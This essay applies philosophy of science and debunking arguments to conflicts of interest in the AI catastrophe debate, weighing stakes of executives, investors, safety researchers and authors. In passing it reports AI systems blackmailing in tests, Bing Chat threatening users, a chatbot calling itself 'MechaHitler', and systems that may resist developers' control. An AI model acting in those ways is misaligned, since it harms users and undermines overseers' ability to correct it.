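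Popper thought that scientific objectivity comes from the "friendly-hostile co-operation of many scientists" (quoted in idiolect's *Popper on scientific objectivity*, 2016), rather than from each researcher ridding herself of bias. A scientist may be completely convinced that nobody can fault his theory, but his colleagues and competitors will take this as a challenge and look for faults. Science can therefore be objective even if none of them is impartial. Popper thought Mannheim overlooked this social side of knowledge because he looked for objectivity in the minds of detached individuals.

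Popper called a researcher's social background a "minor detail" that tends to disappear in the long run, though he admitted it always plays a small part in the short run. This may be too optimistic, because criticism removes an error only if some critic is willing and able to find it, and critics who all depend on the same companies or donors may share the error. Popper also said little about how to organize the institutions that make criticism possible, where someone has to decide who gets a post, a grant or access to an unreleased AI system.

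Relying on the long run to correct mistaken beliefs is a particular problem when the beliefs are about AI catastrophe. If the sceptics are wrong, the decisive evidence might come too late for anyone to learn from it. Mistaken warners might take decades to accept their error, and governments might maintain expensive restrictions in the meantime.

Popper's view that science progresses when scientists refute theories has also lost support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* says that it is no longer plausible as a description of scientific method, although some current approaches still give criticism a role. Adorno objected that some of the most important claims about society cannot be tested one at a time, because he thought no single experiment could show how each social fact depends on society as a whole. Popper would have answered that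 such claims give their defenders too much protection from criticism.

Public criticism can at least be applied to itself without difficulty. Anyone who doubts that it works can say so publicly and give examples of fields in which researchers repeated an error for years. Popper's supporters would have to answer the examples. If they described the doubter's motives instead, they would be doing what Popper accused the socio-analysts of doing.

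### The same objection in ethics

Philosophers have a similar argument about morality. Some claim that people's moral beliefs are unjustified because natural selection produced them for helping their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. Opponents reply that natural selection also shaped the abilities people use to study evolution, so if such an origin discredits a belief, it seems to discredit the theory of evolution too.

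The usual defence is that moral beliefs differ from beliefs about the physical world. People who failed to notice leopards tended to die young, so natural selection favoured some true beliefs about leopards. A biologist has to mention leopards to explain why people can spot them, but she can explain why people disapprove of cruelty by describing the advantages of living in a cooperative group, without saying that cruelty is wrong. The debunker therefore has a reason to be more suspicious of moral beliefs.

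This defence may be incomplete, since the debunker also relies on norms about belief, such as the norm that a person ought to give up a belief if its cause has no connection with its truth. It is not obvious how natural selection could have favoured true norms about belief any more than true norms about cruelty.

A general theorist of interest is in a harder position, because her own theory is among the beliefs she says interest controls. To exempt it, she needs a difference like the one between beliefs about leopards and beliefs about cruelty. That difference may be how quickly people discover their mistakes, since she could claim that interest affects beliefs most when this takes a long time.

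She can usefully apply this version to herself. It gives her good reason to trust an experiment on negotiators that other researchers have repeated, since repeating it could have exposed a mistake in the first result, but much less reason to trust a grand theory about how class shapes the thought of whole centuries.

A person can also use a general principle against an opponent without believing it. Someone who warns of catastrophic AI risk can turn Jensen Huang's remark about self-serving chief executives against him without refuting herself, because she has never claimed that the principle behind it is true.

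### Circular and reflexive theories

A theory is reflexive if it applies to itself. An argument for a theory is circular if it works only for people who already accept the theory. Either property can occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

| Claim | Does it cover the person who makes it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interest alone decides what everyone believes about society | Yes | Reflexive and fatal, because it leaves her no reason to believe it |
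| The same kinds of social cause explain true and false beliefs | Yes | Reflexive and harmless, but it discredits nobody |
| Interest biases most people's judgement to some extent | Yes | Reflexive and harmless, because it only reduces her confidence |
| Our group sees best, as its members can see | No, she exempts her group | Circular |
| Anyone who objects to the theory does so out of interest | She exempts herself | Circular, if she uses it to defend the theory |
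| Tobacco money explains what these reviewers concluded | Usually not | Neither, so it depends on the evidence |

A theory of belief that applies to itself refutes itself only if two conditions are both met. The theory must imply that the influence it describes leaves no connection between belief and truth, and all the support for the theory must come from beliefs under that influence. Bloor's programme does not meet the first condition. The claim that interest biases most people to some extent doesn't meet it either, because a biased judgement can still depend partly on the facts.

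The first claim in the table meets both conditions. A casual version of it is that everyone in the AI dispute believes whatever pays them. If that were true, a listener would be left with the estimate she had before she heard anyone. She could not treat that estimate as neutral, because it is also a belief about AI and her own interests might have produced it.

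## Do the critics have interests too, and does it matter?

A listener who discounts Jensen Huang's opinion of AI risk because his company sold chips is following a rule, even if she has never stated it. To pass the symmetry test, she must apply the same rule to people she agrees with. The test avoids Mannheim's paradox because it doesn't depend on a claim about how all belief works, and both sceptics and people who warn about AI risk can use it.

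### A rule for both sides

The test has four steps:

1. State the discounting rule without mentioning either side.
2. List what each party stands to gain or lose, and keep documented stakes apart from conjecture.
3. Apply the rule to everyone on the list.
4. See which conclusions still have support.

We must choose a rule for discounting people's views because of their interests before we look at whom it excludes, because someone who starts from her opponents' interests can write a rule that excludes only them. "Ignore people who own shares in AI companies" would exclude many sceptics and the founders of Anthropic, but not a campaigner whose salary comes from donors who fear extinction. "Ignore people whose jobs depend on public alarm" would exclude the campaigner but not someone who sells AI chips. "Ignore anyone who gains from being believed" would exclude all of them, but it would leave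 almost nobody to listen to.

A more useful rule would be to give a person's judgement about catastrophic risk less weight if she gains when others accept it, and even less if the stake matters a lot to her and clearly favours her answer. The judgements of people who share a stake should not count as independent of one another. Claims the listener has checked don't need this adjustment.

### Who stands to gain what

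| Party | Documented stake | Answer it favours | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, and Huang while he ran it | A slowdown would threaten chip sales | The risk is small | That sales shaped what Huang believes as well as what he says |
| Meta and Mark Zuckerberg | Meta builds AI models | The risk is small or distant | That this is why Zuckerberg trusts competition and liability to keep developers careful |
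| Investors such as Andrew Ng | His firm AI Fund starts and finances AI companies | The risk is small | That those companies would lose much from rules on catastrophic risk |
| Start-up founders who argue against extinction claims | Their companies depend on AI progress | The risk is small | That they would find the arguments better if they had no company |
| Scholars and journalists who criticize talk of extinction | Some sell books on the subject | Other problems matter more | That competition for grants and readers changed their views |
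| Safety researchers and campaigners | Many depend on employers or donors who fear catastrophe | The risk is serious | That they would worry less in another job |
| Safety researchers and grantmakers with money in AI companies | They gain if the companies grow | Development should continue | How many there are, and how much they own |
| Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI | Their companies' value and reputation | Unclear, since critics disagree about whether alarm helps | That they warn in order to raise that value |

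Ng lists only the interests of people who raise alarm about AI. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in his education company's newsletter, The Batch, he writes that alarm can attract attention and can bring customers to a business that helps developers comply with safety laws, as well as the investment and favourable rules he has mentioned elsewhere. He says he has seen people make mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist. The same could happen to a sceptic who tells an audience of engineers that their work is safe, gets applause and says it more strongly next time.

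Ng adds that anyone's particular motives are hard to guess, that he prefers to argue about the merits, and that people should be open about their own motives. He then declares that he strongly favours open source, meaning AI models that anyone can download and modify. He doesn't mention AI Fund, so readers learn which cause he supports but not what he might gain.

Scholars and journalists often have an obvious interest in promoting one view, but it is not obvious how much that interest influences what they believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from AGI, sell a book called *AI Snake Oil*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares sell *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each pair benefits if the public finds its argument convincing, but having a book to sell is poor evidence of why they believe the argument, since people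 usually write books about things they already believe.

The evidence about grantmakers is thin. One critic within the AI safety movement looked briefly at four funders and reported financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, and none at the Long-Term Future Fund. He gave no amounts. He also suspected that safety researchers who enjoy machine learning too easily conclude that more machine learning, rather than a pause, will make AI safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that many safety researchers he knows entered the field because the arguments persuaded them, and could have found enjoyable technical work elsewhere. Nanda thought it was more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders' motives.

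Some interests have nothing to do with a job. Jaime Sevilla, director of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has said he "selfishly" wants his family and friends to benefit from AI soon. He put the chance that AI will turn out badly for humans at 15 per cent and still favoured faster development. Most people with elderly parents have a similar stake but don't announce it. Listing only documented stakes therefore penalizes candid people, and someone with no listed stake may just not have mentioned one.

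### What the largest stakes predict

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. He coded sentences for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The writers differed widely, and five of the seven showed more of this trust in their later text. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged risks and then managed, justified or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. In the other text, a manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risks.

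Pérez-Urbina also found that 18 of the 19 people in his wider group of leading executives and investors did not sign the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The group includes Dario Amodei, so we can't treat a missing signature as a sign of scepticism. People with large stakes in AI disagree about the danger, but nearly all of them declined to support a pause that would have interrupted their business.

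One letter is limited evidence, and someone could refuse to sign because they thought the pause unworkable. Still, it suggests that a stake in building AI may affect people's views on what should be done more than their views on how dangerous AI is. If so, someone applying the rule to Amodei should discount his judgement that AI might cause a catastrophe less than his judgement that Anthropic ought to keep building.

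### Five authors out of seventeen

Readers can't allow for an interest they don't know about. In one article, seventeen researchers argued that governments should demand strong evidence of risk before committing to far-reaching AI rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as World Labs, Together.ai and Databricks.

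In October 2024 the researchers added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article expressed only their personal views. As Casper and colleagues point out, the note did not name the companies. In July 2025 the same five and others published a further article on evidence-based policy, and its acknowledgements did name companies. These included Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Ion Stoica's Databricks and Anyscale, as well as Meta and Nvidia, for which two other authors had done part-time work and consulting respectively. This answered the complaint better than the note had, but it came too late for anyone who had already relied on the first article.

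The omission was a fault, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong or that the five were responsible for including it. Twelve other people signed the article, and Casper and colleagues reported no undisclosed ties for them. The 2025 article also recommended that governments make AI companies reveal more about their safety practices and protect outside researchers who test their models. Companies have no obvious reason to want either, so those proposals count against the idea that the authors were simply serving the industry.

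Casper and colleagues have a better argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, so even someone who completely trusts all seventeen authors would have to answer it. They say that to get evidence about AI, governments need rules requiring companies to share information, so it makes no sense to wait for the evidence before passing those rules. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report explaining why.

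They also invite readers to guess who made three similar statements about waiting for more evidence. The answers are a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress writing about an AI bill in 2024, and a scientist opposing action on climate change in 1990. The similarity shows that people have used such language to defend an industry. It is weak evidence that the members of Congress were doing so, because someone with honest doubts about the bill would probably have used much the same words.

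People who warn about AI risk can also be suspected of self-interest. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* compares corporate safety research with the tobacco industry's interference in medical research, but it also offers a cynical explanation of why AI leaders stress the danger. They may want to convince regulators that only AI companies can solve the problem, so that regulators let the companies shape their own oversight. Casper and colleagues work on AI safety themselves, so public concern about AI may help their careers. Any influence this had on their article is conjecture, as is any influence of self-interest on the five authors they criticized.

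### "You too"

Suppose a restaurant owner says there are rats in the kitchen across the street. The owner of that kitchen replies that his accuser wants his customers and has rats too. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that his own kitchen is free of rats. A diner who believes both men should avoid both restaurants until an inspector has visited.

The same is true when a warner points to Nvidia's sales and a sceptic answers by pointing to Anthropic's valuation. Both stakes may be real, and both people may be biased. The sceptic has not shown that Nvidia's sales had no effect on Huang, or that Huang was right. Philosophers call this reply *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too", and usually class it as a fallacy when someone uses it to answer a criticism.

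Pointing out that a critic has interests too is a good reply if she wants us to trust her instead. If a safety researcher says that we should ignore Huang because he profits from AI, and accept her estimate of the risk because she is an expert, her own salary becomes relevant. She can accept that her word also loses weight, point to a relevant difference between her stake and his, or stop treating a financial interest as a reason to ignore someone. Otherwise she is asking for an exemption from her own rule. Applied evenly, that rule may leave neither side's word with much weight, and a listener then has to look at the arguments.

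A person can have an interest in making everyone in the debate look corrupt, including herself, because an equal loss of credibility doesn't always hurt both sides equally. If a legislature will act only when somebody convinces it that AI is dangerous, discrediting all the witnesses leaves the law as it is, which suits companies that oppose new rules. If a regulator forbids a system until somebody convinces it that the system is safe, discrediting all the witnesses keeps the ban in place, which suits people who want to stop development.

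### When unequal discounts are fair

We can apply the same rule to both sides and still discount one side's views more than the other's. A larger stake is one good reason to do so, but we should measure a stake by how much it matters to the person. A billionaire may hardly notice losing $10 million, while a researcher who loses her only grant, worth $80,000 a year, could lose her career.

It also matters which claims a speaker's interests favor. Nvidia plainly gained from reassurance about AI, but nobody has shown whether Anthropic gains or loses when its leaders talk about extinction. A listener therefore has better grounds for discounting Huang's reassurance than Amodei's warning. Warnings from a safety charity whose donations rise with public fear can be discounted on the same grounds as Huang's reassurance, because the charity's interest is as clear as Nvidia's.

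A chipmaker, a data-centre builder and an investor all profit if spending on AI continues, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between people with unrelated stakes. The same goes for three charities that share a main donor.

Sharing a speaker's politics or seeing her as an underdog is not a good reason to discount her claims less. People are bad at noticing when they let such sympathies influence them. In *Caution On Bias Arguments*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes an experiment in which supporters of Israel and supporters of the Palestinians watched the same video, which was meant to be neutral. Each group thought it was biased towards the other side.

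He also points out that a person closely affected by an issue may be both more biased and better informed. People can then choose whichever description suits them. In the AI dispute, someone who warns of catastrophe may say that an Anthropic engineer has first-hand knowledge of unreleased systems and that an Nvidia engineer is protecting his shares. A sceptic may say the reverse. To avoid this, a listener could ask a friend to describe each speaker's stake and access to information without revealing the speaker's name or opinion. She would then decide how much to discount each speaker's opinion before learning which side they are on.

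A commenter on Alexander's essay, Jiro, objected that his examples mixed two kinds of dispute. If a king wants to expel a minority, the harm to its members is a reason against expelling them, so their interests are relevant to the argument. Whether cigarettes cause cancer is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on who would lose money if they did. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is also a factual question.

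### Claims that a reader can check

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, and they begin by acknowledging that critics say their work will destroy the world. Their stake is large and clearly favours optimism about AI, so under the rule their general confidence that AI will go well should count for much less, but their arguments need to be assessed separately.

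Barnett and colleagues say that developers made chatbots much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training gives AI systems alien aims, and cite as evidence blackmail in tests and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviours. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. They argue that natural selection can change a brain only through genes, while training directly adjusts the network that produces an AI system's behaviour, so developers should be better able to predict the result.

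A reader can weigh these arguments without knowing who owns Mechanize. She might reply, as one commenter did, that a system far more capable than people could be dangerous even if its aims were entirely human. She might also say that fixing chatbots has worked while developers could still intervene, and that Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about what happens when developers no longer can.

Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in others, which would give developers time to learn. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after they published the essay, could be the kind of useful early warning they predicted, or a sign that control is already weakening. Readers who aren't persuaded by the comparison with Microsoft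 have only the founders' judgement that the period will be long, and the founders' interests are a reason to discount that judgement. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast that engineers will get only one try should be discounted in the same way, since they have built their careers on that danger.

If we apply the rule to both sides, the most confident positions lose the most support. We can't conclude that the risk is negligible just because successful people in the industry say so, or that it is high just because safety researchers do. We can still use the test results, the record of improving control, the warnings from staff who risked their jobs, and the judgements of people with less at stake. These people include the superforecasters, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction lay between Ng's and Evan Hubinger's.

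### Warners who suspect their own side

Some of the sharpest criticism of biased thinking about AI has come from people who take the danger seriously. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, argued that saying AGI would probably arrive within 20 years amounted to a scam. She thought most of the people involved were deceiving themselves rather than lying.

Taylor gave examples of bold claims that had brought in money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years, and the project received 1.3 billion euros from the European Union. When Japan started an ambitious AI programme in 1982, some American computer scientists reportedly exaggerated the threat to get more funding from their own government. She also described how researchers rebuked the critic Gary Marcus for finding fault with current methods without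 proposing better ones. If only people with a plan for building AGI may criticize such plans, the public will mostly hear from people who are optimistic about progress.

Alexander answered that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards late dates, and that "scam" was the wrong word for honest but biased reasoning. Another participant said that many researchers feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement ended in disappointment, which gave them a reason to predict slow progress.

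Later events provide a better reply. Six years later, a participant who had sided with Taylor wrote that AI's promoters had been right in 2019 that others underrated it, "whatever their incentives". The 20 years are not over, so the original forecast could still fail. But anyone who took the promoters' incentives as evidence that progress would be slow was wrong, even if Taylor described those incentives correctly.

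Alexander's essay on bias arguments followed from this exchange. He later acquired a stake of his own as a co-author of *AI 2027*. He thinks it is fair to point out a bias if doing so gives people surprising information, if the bias can be measured, or if a less biased source is available. The five authors' undisclosed ties count as surprising information, but the well-known fact that Nvidia sells chips does not. Otherwise, he thinks it is best for people to look for their own biases. Some communists had treated him badly, and he suspected this had biased him against communism, so he read more communist books.

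Taylor had already answered this advice. She wrote that readers who aren't experts can't judge the technical arguments alone, because they depend on other people to bring papers to their attention and tell them which are accurate, so they have to think about those people's incentives. Alexander also assumes that anyone with some self-awareness has already allowed for her own biases. The debating judges who expected a bias are evidence against that, because their community remained biased.

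Seth Herd, who studied the brain mechanisms of bias before he turned to AI alignment in 2022, thinks people on both sides are too confident. Experiments usually find modest biases in how people choose, judge and remember evidence, but he argues that these compound. He guesses that bias multiplies the odds a fairly careful thinker gives her favoured conclusion by 1.25 when she frames the question, 1.1 when she selects evidence, 1.12 when she evaluates it and 1.1 when she remembers it, or about 1.7 in total. He applies the same factor again for the influence of people she trusts, which brings the total to nearly 2.9, then reduces it to 2.3 because the biases won't all push the same way. She would then have about 70 per cent confidence in a claim that deserves 50 per cent.

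Herd admits that these numbers are rough guesses, partly based on experiments with students. Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable, since people who start with different information should react differently to the same new fact. One commenter added that a person should be very suspicious when she disagrees with experts, but not infinitely so, because she may have found a real flaw in their argument. The model also gives no reason to favour either side, since it implies that confident warners and confident sceptics should both be less sure.

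His most useful example is about how forecasters frame the question, not about money. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5 per cent. Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid disaster, and put the risk above 90 per cent. The form of the list can matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives each of six steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The risk is about 5 per cent if all six are necessary for disaster, but about 95 per cent if all six are necessary for safety. A forecaster on either side can check herself by filling in both kinds of list, and if she gets 5 per cent from one and 95 from the other, she has not yet worked out what she believes.
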